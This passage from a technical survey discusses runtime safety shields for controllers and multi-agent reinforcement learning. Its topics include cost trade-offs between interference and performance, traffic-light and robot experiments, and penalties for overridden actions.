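where $\lambda$ is the trade-off weight, a number between 0 and 1. With $\lambda=1$, only interference counts and the shield never overrides anything. With $\lambda=0$, overrides are free and the shield in effect replaces the controller. Avni and colleagues suggest a low $\lambda$ for a poor controller and a high one for a good controller.

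The maximum in the formula treats the controller as an adversary that proposes whatever makes the combined cost highest. This assumption is cautious, since a learned controller may have undiscovered bugs. Avni and colleagues concede that it is also crude, because the controller and the shield usually have similar goals.

To compute the shield, Avni and colleagues solve a game in which the controller proposes an action, the shield accepts or replaces it, and chance determines the next state. An optimal shield's choice depends only on the proposed action, the state of the plant model and the states of the two automata, so the shield can be stored as a lookup table. Minimising the two costs separately would avoid the need for $\lambda$, but they knew of no general algorithm for stochastic games with two such average costs.

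### Costs that depend on history

A weighted automaton can also make the cost of an override depend on earlier overrides. In an example from Avni and colleagues, the first override in an unbroken series costs 1 and each further one costs 2. The automaton needs two states to record whether the shield overrode the controller at the previous step. If the shield overrides four of eight steps, the total is $1+2+2+2=7$ when the four are consecutive and 4 when it overrides every other step.

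This cost favours short interventions, but it may make the shield switch repeatedly between its own choice and the controller's. A designer who prefers one long intervention can swap the numbers, so that four consecutive overrides cost $2+1+1+1=5$ and four separate ones cost 8.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' cost function depends only on the current proposal and output, so it cannot represent either preference. It also cannot represent the rising costs from the section on fairness, where the cost of stopping a robot depends on how often the shield stopped it in the last five conflicts. A weighted automaton can represent these costs by using a different state for each possible record of the last five conflicts. If the shield stops exactly one of two robots in every conflict, the automaton needs $2^5=32$ states for these records, plus some for the start. The shield's table grows by the same factor.

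The performance cost can also depend on past behavior, for example to penalize lights that change too often. *Minimizing Expected Cost Under Hard Boolean Constraints, with Applications to Quantitative Synthesis* (Almagor, Kupferman and Velner, 2016) uses small automata this way for chip design. A two-state automaton can penalize every change in a signal's value, and such changes are the main source of a chip's power consumption.

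### When an override pays

Suppose seven cars are waiting on a north–south road and three on an east–west road. In one step, a green light lets two cars leave a road, one from each side, and no new cars arrive. The performance cost is the difference between the number of cars waiting on each road after the step. The controller proposes green for east–west, which would leave seven cars on the north–south road and one on the east–west road, for a cost of 6. Green for north–south would leave five and three, for a cost of 2.

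If an override costs 1, passing on the proposal has a combined cost of $6(1-\lambda)$ and overriding it has a combined cost of $\lambda + 2(1-\lambda)$. The override pays if

$$4(1-\lambda) > \lambda, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \lambda < \tfrac{4}{5}.$$

In general, an override that costs $c$ and lowers the performance cost by $G$ pays if $\lambda < G/(G+c)$.

With several agents, $c$ is the joint interference cost, so this threshold depends on the agent weights. If a gain of 4 requires overriding an agent with weight 1, the threshold is 4/5. If it requires overriding an agent with weight 3, the threshold is 4/7. At $\lambda=0.7$, the shield overrides the first agent but not the second. Doubling all the weights makes the shield override less often, although it would not affect a shield that only ranks replacements.

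The example covers one step, but the shield minimises long-run averages. If the override kept the difference between the queues four cars smaller for three steps, the gain would be 12 and the threshold 12/13. Measuring waiting time in seconds instead of minutes would also multiply the gain by 60, so $\lambda=0.5$ has no fixed meaning until the designer has chosen the scales of both costs.

### Traffic lights in a simulated city

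Avni and colleagues tested their shields in the traffic simulator SUMO. They trained a neural network for about an hour and a half to control the lights at two junctions. Then they computed a shield for one junction and placed a copy at each. The shield's only input was the number of cars waiting on each of the four roads, counted up to six. Its performance cost was the difference between the two directions, as in the example above, and each override had a cost of 1. The shield's table had 2,592 entries and took up about 60 KB, compared with about 3 MB for the controller.

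They judged the results by the total waiting time of all cars, which is not the cost that the shield minimises. In the traffic they had trained the controller on, a shield with $\lambda=0.4$ still reduced the waiting time, which they had not expected. Much lower values increased it, because the shield then often overrode a controller that was better than the shield. From 0.5 upwards, the shield never intervened. With the costs as stated, the one-step example would still favour an override at 0.5, so the two scores may have had different scales in the implementation. For most values of $\lambda$, the shield overrode the controller well under 10% of the time.

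The shield helped more in conditions that were new to the controller. Avni and colleagues simulated a rush hour by greatly increasing the north–south traffic, and they raised the shield's penalty for cars waiting in that direction. Waiting times fell for most values of $\lambda$ below 0.7. Changing the arrival probabilities in the shield's model instead of the penalty worked less well.

They also trained six controllers, each on traffic with a different share of cars, from 65% to 90%, driving straight through the city on the main road. Without a shield, the controller trained at 90% did better than the one trained at 65% even when the actual share was 65%. With a shield, the gap between the best and worst controllers was much smaller, so the choice of training traffic mattered less.

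One traffic-light controller performed well for about half of a simulation, then kept the main road's light red permanently. The shield kept traffic flowing with only 20 overrides in total. A shield that enforces only a safety rule would not have intervened, because a permanent red light cannot cause a collision.

A shield can also add a goal the controller lacks. To give buses priority, Avni and colleagues replaced the queue lengths with the buses' positions in the queues and used the sum of those positions as the performance cost. With a low $\lambda$, buses waited less, but traffic as a whole waited longer.

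### Modelling the controller by probabilities

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* drops the adversary and predicts the controller's behaviour from what it has done so far. A state of the model consists of the four queue lengths and the controller's current command. After the shield chooses the lights, probabilities determine the next queues and the next command. The shield is now the only player, so the game becomes a Markov decision process, which is easier to solve. The combined cost is

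$$\gamma\,P + (1-\gamma)\,I.$$

Here $\gamma$ multiplies the performance cost, whereas Avni and colleagues' $\lambda$ multiplies the interference cost. A high $\gamma$ therefore leads to more overrides and a high $\lambda$ to fewer. The two weights are related by $\gamma = 1-\lambda$.

The method updates its probabilities while the system runs. It keeps a count for each possible next state. After every observation, it multiplies all the counts by a factor below 1 and adds 1 to the count of the state that occurred. Older observations therefore lose influence, and the model can adapt to changes in traffic. In the paper's example, a state has 162 possible next states, each with an initial count of 1. With a factor of 0.9, a single observation raises the estimated probability of the observed state from 0.6% to 1.3%. In the experiments, the method computed a new shield every 500 seconds after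 a start-up period.

The first experiment used a single crossing. The controller gave each direction 20 seconds of green in turn, which worked well until the share of cars on the east-to-west road rose to 65% after 500 seconds. The performance cost was the difference between the longest queues in the two directions. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.5 and compared override costs of 5, 7 and 9. These correspond to $\lambda$ values of 5/6, 7/8 and 9/10 in Avni and colleagues' formula when the override cost in that formula is 1.

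At first, the model counted at most three cars per road, so it could not represent a difference above 3. Even an override that cost 5 could therefore be worthwhile only through its effect over several steps. The method raised the limits whenever a longer queue appeared, and the shields with higher override costs started to intervene later. The longest queue recorded from the east reached 11 cars with costs of 5 and 7, and 14 cars with a cost of 9. In the end, all three shields overrode the controller equally often and achieved the same waiting times, which were orders of magnitude below those of the controller alone.

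In another experiment, the researchers placed shields at six junctions in a simulated part of Helsinki and blocked a section of highway for 5,000 seconds, which sent cars on a detour along smaller roads. The controller suited the usual highway traffic, and without shields the detour became congested. The shields again reduced the total waiting time by orders of magnitude. A test of bus priority confirmed the earlier result that buses gain at the expense of other vehicles.

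None of these experiments tests a joint cost across agents. Each junction has its own shield, which weighs overrides at that junction against the queues there, so no shield chooses which of two junctions to override. If a green light at one junction sends a column of cars to the next, the first junction's shield does not count the effect on the second junction. The city-wide waiting times do include effects between junctions, and these evidently did not cancel the gains in Helsinki. A joint shield would be hard to compute because, even with at most three cars counted per road, six junctions with four roads each have $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, combinations of queue lengths.

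### Synthesis times and the Tempest tool

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* also compares how long the two methods take to compute a shield for one junction, with a time limit of 900 seconds:

| Queue limit | Controller as adversary | Controller as probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 s | 0.063 s |
| 6 | 14.3 s | 0.079 s |
| 8 | 377 s | 0.124 s |
| 9 | 632 s | 0.158 s |
| 10 | over 900 s | 0.224 s |
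| 30 | over 900 s | 15.481 s |

At a queue limit of 9, modelling the controller with probabilities is 4,000 times as fast, and the researchers report that the resulting shields performed equally well. But the probabilities reflect past behaviour, so if a controller fails in a new way, the expected cost is a poor predictor of what happens until the method has observed enough of the failure.

The two programs also used different algorithms. *TEMPEST* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that can also solve games with an adversary. On the same traffic problem, the tool was orders of magnitude faster than Avni and colleagues' program. If it solved the same game, part of the gap in the table comes from the algorithm rather than the change of model.

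Tempest computes two kinds of shield. Safety-shields block an action if its probability of staying safe over the next few steps is too low. Optimal-shields minimise a long-run average cost, which can be a weighted sum of performance and interference. In one example, a corridor in a robot's warehouse may be blocked, and an optimal-shield assigns a cost to waiting and sends the robot on a detour once that cost is too high. The warehouse models had between 5,184 and 186,624 states, and the shield corrected only one robot.

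The tool uses $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for its safety thresholds, so the same two letters have different meanings in three closely related works:

| Work | $\lambda$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Avni and colleagues | Weight of interference | An action, not a weight |
| *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* | Factor that discounts old observations | Weight of performance |
| Pranger and colleagues | Safety threshold relative to the safest action | Absolute safety threshold |

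### Keeping safety out of the sum

A weighted sum alone does not guarantee safety, because it treats a collision as one cost among others. Suppose a collision adds 1,000 to the performance cost, an override costs 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A proposal with a 0.05% chance of causing a collision has an expected collision cost of 0.5, which is less than the cost of an override, so the shield lets it through. Raising the collision penalty lowers the risk that the shield accepts, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

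Long-run averages can also fail to penalize collisions. A single collision contributes $1000/T$ to the average after $T$ steps, and this tends to zero as $T$ grows. A shield that allows one crash, or a hundred, can therefore have the same score as a shield that allows none. Avni and colleagues claim only that violations of their bus-priority rule essentially disappear in the long run, which may be good enough for bus priority but is not good enough for preventing collisions.

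A designer can avoid both problems by minimising costs only over the safe actions, as Meyer and colleagues do for controllers. For a shield with winning region $W$, the rule for a single step is

$$\bar a \in \arg\min_{\bar a \,:\, \delta(g,l,\bar a)\in W} \bigl[\lambda\, c(a,\bar a) + (1-\lambda)\,P(g,l,\bar a)\bigr],$$

where $P(g,l,\bar a)$ is the performance cost of output $\bar a$ in state $g$ after observation $l$. Within the model, no choice of $\lambda$ or of agent weights can now cause a collision. With $\lambda=1$, the shield passes on every safe proposal, as Bharadwaj and colleagues require. With a lower $\lambda$, it may also override safe proposals when this improves performance enough. The performance cost can be anything the designer wants to keep low. Meyer and colleagues mention energy use, jerky movement and deviation from a reference value.

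Avni and colleagues also state when a cost computed for the model holds for the real system. Their model groups similar real states into cells. If each cell's cost is at least as high as that of every real state in it, the worst-case cost in the model is an upper bound on the real one. Limiting the queues to six cars violates this condition, because 20 waiting cars are then treated as six, which understates the cost. They therefore claim no performance guarantee for the real junction.

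Designers often want safety in the worst case but good performance on average, a combination that Almagor and colleagues study. If the rule that must always hold is a safety rule, the problem stays simple because removing the unsafe actions leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. An algorithm can then find an optimal fixed choice for each state in polynomial time.

A liveness rule, which requires that something good eventually happens, is harder to combine with costs. In an example from Almagor and colleagues, the system can try to satisfy its rule at low cost, which may fail, or satisfy it with certainty at an average cost of 10. By trying the low-cost option for longer and longer before switching to the certain one, it can bring its expected cost as close to 1 as desired, but never to exactly 1, because the rule must hold even if every attempt fails. A strategy with finite memory can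 count only a limited number of failures. A long enough run of failures is almost certain to occur at some point, so every such strategy costs 10. An optimal shield for a rule of this kind may therefore not exist, and a shield that fits in a finite table may be far from the best possible cost.

### Adjusting enforcement at run time

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that enforce $\omega$-regular rules, a broad class that includes safety rules, liveness rules and combinations of the two. For example, a warehouse robot must never drop a parcel (safety) and must eventually deliver it (liveness). The shield changes the probabilities with which the controller picks its actions, rather than minimising a weighted sum, and an operator can adjust the size of the change while the system runs.

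The shield relies on a strategy template, which puts restrictions on some of the actions in the model:

- the shield must never allow an unsafe action;
- it may allow a "co-live" action only finitely often;
- if the system keeps returning to the states where a "live group" of actions is available, it must keep taking some action from the group.

Let $\mu(a)$ be the probability that the controller assigns to action $a$. The shield first computes

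$$\mu''(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \text{ is unsafe},\\ \mu(a) - \gamma\, n_a & \text{if } a \text{ is co-live},\\ \mu(a) + \gamma\, m_H & \text{if } a \text{ belongs to a live group } H,\\ \mu(a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of times the system has taken $a$, and $m_H$ is the number of visits to the group's states since it last took an action from the group. The parameter $\gamma$, which has yet another meaning here, sets the strength of enforcement. The shield sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest so they sum to 1. It then drops every action whose probability is at or below a threshold $\theta$ and rescales again.

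Suppose a robot's controller turns left towards its reward with probability 0.9 and right towards a charging station with probability 0.1, and the rule requires it to keep visiting the station. With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\theta=0.05$, three visits to this spot without a right turn raise the value for turning right to 0.4. After rescaling, the probability is $0.4/1.3$, or about 31%. If the robot never turned right, the shield would rule out turning left after 170 visits, or after 17 with $\gamma=1$. An operator could keep $\gamma$ low in normal operation and raise it when the battery runs down, but Avni and colleagues' $\lambda$ is fixed once the shield is computed. Safety remains a hard constraint because unsafe actions have probability zero whatever the value of $\gamma$.

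Anand and colleagues measure interference by how far the shield shifts the probabilities, multiplied by a cost that may depend on the whole history. In the example, the shield moves about 21 percentage points of probability from left to right, so with a history cost of 5, the interference cost of that step is about 1.04. They prove that if the template contains only live groups, suitable values of $\gamma$ and $\theta$ can make the expected average cost as small as desired. This does not hold for unsafe actions, because the shield must keep intervening if a controller keeps proposing them. The energy shields of Cano and colleagues also intervene at random. With these shields, a steeper energy function always leads to fewer violations, so a binary search can find the least intrusive shield that meets a target.

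Anand and colleagues tested their shields on 383 random grids in which a robot collected rewards and also had to keep visiting a certain region. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. A higher $\gamma$ led to more visits but less reward, especially when the region was far from the rewards. For comparison, they made the controller's choices more random, which also leads the robot to the region eventually. At similar levels of reward, their shield produced far more visits than the added randomness did. They did not compare it with Avni and colleagues' shields because that software was not accessible.

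They also tried the shield on a simulated lunar lander whose controller could land safely but not necessarily on the pad. The shield used a crude grid that ignored most of the lander's physics, so the proofs did not apply. With a well-chosen $\gamma$, the lander still came down quickly and safely on the pad in 87% of 200 runs, according to a later version of the paper, *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026). That version also adds tests on Overcooked-AI, a game in which several agents cook together. The shield ensures that they keep producing soups that meet extra recipe requirements. But the interference measure has no agent weights, so it cannot be set to favor overriding one cook rather than another.

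## Penalising learning agents for overridden actions

A learning agent updates its policy from records of what it did and what followed. When a shield overrides the agent, the environment responds to a different action from the one the agent proposed. The designer therefore has to decide which action to record and whether to add a learner penalty, a negative reward for proposing the unsafe action.

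### What the learner records

Take again the two robots in neighbouring corridor cells, where blue proposes to stay, orange proposes to move left into blue's cell and the shield makes orange stay. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes four kinds of record that orange's learning algorithm could use:

| Method | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Left | What orange earned by staying |
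| Penalty | Left | The same, minus the penalty |
| Safe action | Stay | What orange earned by staying |
| Both | Left, and separately stay | With the penalty for left, without it for stay |

Without a penalty, orange learns that proposing "left" here leads to the same result as proposing "stay". This is accurate while the shield is in place, but it gives orange no reason to prefer the safe proposal. With a penalty, the estimated value of "left" falls below that of "stay". If the algorithm records only the safe action, orange learns the value of "stay", but its estimate for "left" does not change. If that estimate started too high, orange keeps proposing the move. Recording both actions corrects both estimates.

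When a shield overrides an action, the choice of learning algorithm limits which actions the agent can learn from. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) explain in *Safety Filtering While Training* that on-policy algorithms have to record the action the agent proposed, because they learn only from actions that their current policy chose. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from the shield's replacement action, as if an expert had demonstrated it.

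*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that penalising the agent for each intervention improved training on two standard single-agent control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor.

### Reliance on the shield

An agent that trains behind a shield never has the accidents that would teach it to avoid danger. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) studied the consequences in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The learning agent steers one snake and loses if it crashes into the other. A pre-shield blocks risky moves before the agent chooses. In some training runs, the agent received −100 for every blocked move, whether or not it would have chosen that move. This was the same penalty as for losing the game.

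After 270,000 training steps, the researchers had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one. These are the results for agents rewarded for cutting off the other snake:

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, penalty | 741 | 925 |

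When tested without a shield, the agent trained with one won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without one. Adding the penalty closed less than half of this gap. Könighofer and colleagues suspect that the agents had trouble linking the penalty to the danger, because the penalty applies to moves that might lead to a crash several steps later. They tested two levels of strictness but only one penalty size, so a different size might have worked better.

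All four agents won about equally often with the shield active, so relying on it matters mainly if it may be absent or fail. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent may come to depend on its safety filter, but see no problem if the filter stays on after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports this view with a proof that a policy trained behind a filter, without taking safety into account, can reach the same long-run performance as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. The proof concerns the limit of training and gives little indication of how quickly an agent gets there.

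A controller trained without the filter, however, is unprepared for overrides. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues flew a small drone with a controller trained without a filter or any penalty for breaking limits. Once they added the filter, the drone followed its path poorly. Such a controller may keep pushing against a limit while the filter keeps stopping it, which makes the movement jerky. A controller trained with the filter and a penalty for corrections flew the drone more smoothly and followed the path more closely.

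Training behind a filter does not have to increase the number of overrides. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) shows three training episodes of a drifting car. The filter corrected the steering heavily in the early episode and much less in the later ones.

### The central-shield algorithm

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues apply penalties to groups of agents. At each step, their algorithm sets every agent's penalty to zero and looks up the shield's output, which changes as few of the proposed actions as possible. Each agent $k$ then receives the penalty

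$$\rho_t^k = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } \bar a_t^k \neq a_t^k,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a fixed negative number. The algorithm returns the penalty separately from the ordinary reward, so the learning algorithm can combine the two numbers in any of the ways above. In the corridor example, $c$ is −1 and only orange pays.

Orange could have avoided the penalty by proposing "stay" itself. The same is true of any agent overridden by a shield that minimises a weighted sum of overrides at each step. If the agent had proposed its replacement action, and the others had proposed the same actions as before, the shield would not have overridden it. The cost of the joint action that the shield chose would have been lower by that agent's weight, and the only other joint actions with a lower cost than before would also have kept the agent's proposal.

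Penalties therefore encourage agents to give way as the shield would have made them. This reduces overrides, but it also builds the shield's choices about who gives way into the agents' policies. A designer who later changes the agent weights may have to retrain the agents.

### The wrong agent may pay

The rule penalises the agents that the shield overrides, who may not be the ones that caused the danger. If the shield in the example moved blue out of the way instead, blue would receive −1 for standing still, while orange would get its chosen cell without a penalty.

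Agent weights make this imbalance more systematic. If the cost function assigns 2 to overriding blue and 1 to overriding orange, the shield overrides orange every time the two meet head-on. After 100 such meetings, orange has a total penalty of −100 and blue has none, although both proposed to enter the same cell each time. Making the penalty proportional to the agent's weight does not help, because an agent that the shield never overrides still receives no penalty.

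The three-drone example from the section on agent weights has the same problem. When A comes too close to both B and C, A's high weight makes the shield move B and C instead. B and C receive the penalties, and A, the only drone involved in both conflicts, learns nothing from them.

The way a shield shares overrides also affects how large a penalty has to be. Suppose one robot in a head-on meeting always proposes to enter the free cell. For the other, entering first is worth $G$ more than waiting. If it proposes to enter too, the shield lets it through with probability $q$ and otherwise stops it with a penalty of size $|c|$. Its expected gain from proposing to enter is

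$$qG-(1-q)\,|c|,$$

so waiting is better only if $|c| > qG/(1-q)$. The table gives this threshold for three ways of sharing overrides, assuming that the robots know only how often the shield stops them and not whose turn it is.

| Shield's rule | Penalty that makes orange wait | Penalty that makes blue wait |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop orange | Any | None is large enough |
| Stop orange twice, then blue once | More than $G/2$ | More than $2G$ |
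| Alternate | More than $G$ | More than $G$ |

Rotating overrides is fairer, but it gives both robots a chance of winning each conflict. If the penalty is small, both may then try to enter every time. If it is large, each prefers to wait when it expects the other to enter, and two cautious learners may both wait.

### Penalties by cause

A designer could decide penalties separately from overrides. One way is to penalise an agent only if the joint proposal would have been safe had that agent alone taken a neutral action, such as waiting. In the first corridor example, this rule penalises only orange, because orange could have prevented the collision by waiting, whereas blue was already waiting.

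In a head-on meeting, either robot could have prevented the collision by waiting, so both receive the penalty, including the one the shield lets through. The expected gain from proposing to enter becomes $qG-|c|$. A penalty larger than $G$ now makes waiting the better choice for blue, even if the shield always lets blue through.

This test fails if no single agent could have prevented the danger. When three robots propose to enter the same cell, the other two would still collide if one waited, so the test penalises none of them. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result, still assigns penalties in such cases. If the agents switch to their neutral actions one at a time, in random order, each agent's share of the penalty is the probability that its switch restores safety. The three robots each get a third. For the drones, if switching A alone or B and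 C together would restore safety, A gets two thirds and B and C get a sixth each.

With $n$ agents, an exact calculation may require checking up to $2^n$ combinations of switches, though a designer could sample random orders instead. Choosing the neutral action is harder, because for a car on a motorway, either braking or holding speed may cause an accident. The designer has to make this choice before calculating blame, and it amounts to a judgement about who has right of way.

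### How large the penalty should be

Wagener and colleagues study penalties for a single agent that may have to work without its shield after training, for example because the shield needs too much computing power. When the backup policy takes over, the learning algorithm treats the episode as finished and gives a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the agent receives the penalty and also loses any reward it could still have earned.

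They prove that with any negative reward, however small, the best policy never triggers an intervention. This requires that the agent always have an action the shield would accept. Otherwise, the best policy may collect rewards on the way to a state where an intervention is unavoidable. In one of their experiments, a simulated running robot had to keep part of its body within a certain height range. With a simple shield based on predicted height, the robot never broke the limit in training but consistently broke it afterwards. The researchers think this was probably because the robot sometimes had no acceptable action. Policies trained with shields that planned several steps ahead were safe without the shields.

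The size of the penalty matters because learning algorithms rarely find the exact best policy. Suppose a policy's expected total reward in training, penalties included, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Wagener and colleagues show that removing the shield raises its probability of an unsafe event by at most $\varepsilon/|c|$. (They weight later steps less, using the discount factor $\gamma$.) Compared with any other policy, its task reward is lower by at most

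$$\Bigl(|c|+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigr)P+\varepsilon,$$

where $P$ is the discounted probability that the other policy would trigger an intervention. For example, let $\gamma=0.99$, $P=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 reduces the bound on the added risk from 5 percentage points to 0.5. The bound on the lost reward rises only from 1.06 to 1.15, on a scale where the highest possible total is 100. This favours larger penalties, as long as they do not make the problem so hard to learn that $\varepsilon$ grows as well.

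A constant penalty also treats a slightly unsafe proposal like a very dangerous one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe a more general form,

$$R^\alpha = R - \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(a,\bar a),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ measures the correction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared size of the correction worked best in their experiments. A proposal that is 3 m/s too fast then costs nine times as much as one that is 1 m/s too fast. In a group whose filter spreads each correction over all the agents, every agent would pay a little, including those that did nothing dangerous.

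Penalising accidents differs from penalising overrides because, without a shield, nothing prevents an agent from taking an unsafe action and incurring the penalty. Brorholt and colleagues trained controllers with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for safety violations on five systems, including a car's cruise control and an oil pump. Unshielded controllers with low penalties had the lowest task costs but broke the safety rules. Higher penalties improved safety but did not guarantee it.

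### Experiments with groups of agents

The 2021 grid-map tests by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, described in the first section, show a similar pattern for pairs of unshielded agents. With CQ-learning, collisions fell quickly at a fairly low penalty but did not reach zero. One likely reason is that agents still chose 5% of their actions at random during evaluation, and a penalty, unlike a shield, cannot prevent a random step into another agent.

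In the main comparison, agents received a reward of 100 for reaching the target and penalties of 30 for a collision and 1 for each move. The researchers trained CQ-learning agents for 1,000 episodes with and without a central shield and repeated this ten times. The table gives average results from the evaluation that followed.

| Map | Fewest possible steps | Steps, no shield | Steps, shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield |
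|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 | 7.03 | 89.53 | 93.85 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 | 12.08 | 88.96 | 88.44 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 | 28.38 | 30.38 | 73.94 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 | 11.97 | 84.78 | 88.44 |

The shield prevented all collisions and lowered the reward only on Pentagon, where the drop was slight. The large gain on the MIT map is weaker evidence for shields than it seems, because CQ-learning did unusually badly there. Independent learners without a shield also had no collisions on that map, and their average reward of 77.33 was higher than that of the shielded agents.

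A second set of experiments used four agents and a different learning algorithm, MADDPG. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in a task called "cross" (roughly once per 100 episodes) and 14,419 times in one called "antipodal" (roughly seven times per ten episodes). The shielded runs used several smaller shields, each covering part of the map, instead of a central one, and had no collisions. Rewards were similar in "cross", but the unshielded agents earned more in "antipodal". Their penalty for each collision was only 1, so these figures do not show what a stronger penalty would have achieved.

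None of these experiments varied the shield's own constant $c$ or set it to zero. The shield both corrected and penalised the agents' actions, so comparing shielded with unshielded agents does not separate the two effects. The corrections alone are enough to explain the absence of collisions, but the differences in reward could come from either the corrections or the penalties.

Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Tackling Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Shielding*, also penalised agents for proposing unsafe actions. They tested four CQ-learning agents on each of four maps, with shields that merge and split as the agents move. There were again no collisions, and the shielded agents earned more reward than unshielded ones. This study did not vary the penalty either, so the gain could come from the shields' corrections, the penalties or both.

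## Costs when each agent has its own shield

A shield that minimises a joint cost needs every agent's proposed action and the set of safe combinations. The game used to build such a shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues estimate that 20 agents on a 50×50 grid would need a game with about $10^{104}$ states. Designers therefore often build a separate shield for each agent or each small area. These local shields still need a rule for which agent gives way, and that rule acts as a cost function even if nobody has specified any costs.

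### Shields for regions

In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues introduced factored shields, each of which monitors one region and the agents in it. In the six-cell corridor, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and the other covers cells 4 to 6. A move from cell 4 to cell 3 counts as a request to leave one shield and join the other. If either shield blocks the move, the robot takes a default action, here "stay".

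Suppose blue is waiting in cell 3 and orange proposes to enter from cell 4. The shield for cells 1 to 3 refuses the request, so orange stays in cell 4. A central shield with a counting cost could have moved blue to cell 2 instead, at the same cost. At this border, the factored shield behaves as if overriding the robot already inside had a higher cost than overriding the one trying to enter. The default action also makes an overridden robot wait, even when backing off would delay its task less.

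Region borders can cause overrides that a central shield would avoid. Suppose orange proposes to move from cell 4 to an empty cell 3, while a green robot behind it proposes to move from cell 5 to cell 4. The two moves are safe together, but the shield for cells 4 to 6 makes green wait because the other shield might block orange's move. The interference cost is 1, whereas it would be 0 with a central shield.

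Factored shields can handle more agents than a central one, but each region's shield still has to cover every combination of actions by the agents it may contain. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) points out that factoring the shield therefore saves little computation if many agents meet in the same region.

### Priority orders at run time

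Raju and colleagues' method (preprint 2019, journal 2021) plans corrections while the agents are moving. Nearby agents share their planned paths for the next $\ell$ steps. If two paths conflict, the agent with the lowest priority looks for a new path around those of the higher-priority agents. If a conflict remains, the agent with the next-lowest priority does the same.

An agent drops to the lowest priority when it reaches its goal, so the others move up. Long journeys are cut into blocks of $\ell$ steps, and the end of each block counts as a goal. Every agent therefore reaches the top of the order at some point, which leads to the bound on deviations mentioned earlier. The top agent needs at most $n\ell$ steps to reach its goal. An agent that starts at the bottom may have to wait for $n-1$ others to do so before it gets its own turn, which gives

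$$(n-1)\,n\ell + n\ell = n^2\ell.$$

This quadratic bound comes from the proof, although the paper's introduction describes it as linear in the number of agents. For 50 agents that look ten steps ahead, the bound is 25,000 steps. This rules out endless waiting but is of little use for scheduling deliveries.

The largest tests used up to 60 agents on a 50×50 grid. With 50 agents and a look-ahead of ten steps, Raju and colleagues report a total planning time per detected collision of 1.67 seconds in the best case and 83.5 seconds in the worst, when all the agents interfere with one another. A delay that long is practical only if the agents can stop and wait, as the method assumes.

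### A priority order as a set of weights

A strict priority order corresponds to agent weights in which each agent outweighs all lower-ranked agents together. If agent 1 has the highest rank, the condition is

$$w_i > \sum_{j>i} w_j \quad\text{for every agent } i.$$

For three agents, the weights 4, 2 and 1 reproduce the order because each agent's weight exceeds the combined weight of all lower-ranked agents. When a shield could override either of two different sets of agents, the set that costs more is always the one containing the highest-ranked agent not shared by both. For example, overriding agents 2 and 3 costs 3, while overriding agent 1 alone costs 4. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the two options would both cost 3.

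The smallest whole-number weights that reproduce a strict priority order double at each rank. With 50 agents, the top weight is $2^{49}$, or about 563 trillion. Under either the weights or the priority order, the shield would stop 49 drones to avoid stopping the top-ranked one, but a designer who would never set a cost that high may still choose the priority order.

With such weights, a shield can find the lowest-cost override by going through the agents from highest to lowest rank. It keeps an agent's proposal if some safe joint action includes that proposal and all those it has already kept. Otherwise, it overrides the agent. This takes one check per agent, but each check requires knowing which joint actions are safe.

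Raju and colleagues' method starts replanning with the lowest-priority agent and can miss the lowest-cost override. Suppose agent 2's path crosses those of both agent 1 and agent 3, and agent 2 has a detour that avoids both. Agent 3 has the lowest priority, so it replans first to avoid agent 2. Agent 2 then replans to avoid agent 1. With weights of 4, 2 and 1 for agents 1, 2 and 3, these overrides cost 3, although changing only agent 2's path would have cost 2.

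The method also departs from a strict priority order when a low-priority agent cannot find a safe path. That agent may then push other agents one step aside, including any higher-ranked agent except the top one.

### Merging onto a highway

Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, use a priority order for self-driving cars that share the road with human drivers. A roadside computer gives each self-driving car the score

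$$p_i = 0.5\,m_i + \frac{x_i}{L} - \log\frac{d_i}{t_h v_i} + \sigma_i.$$

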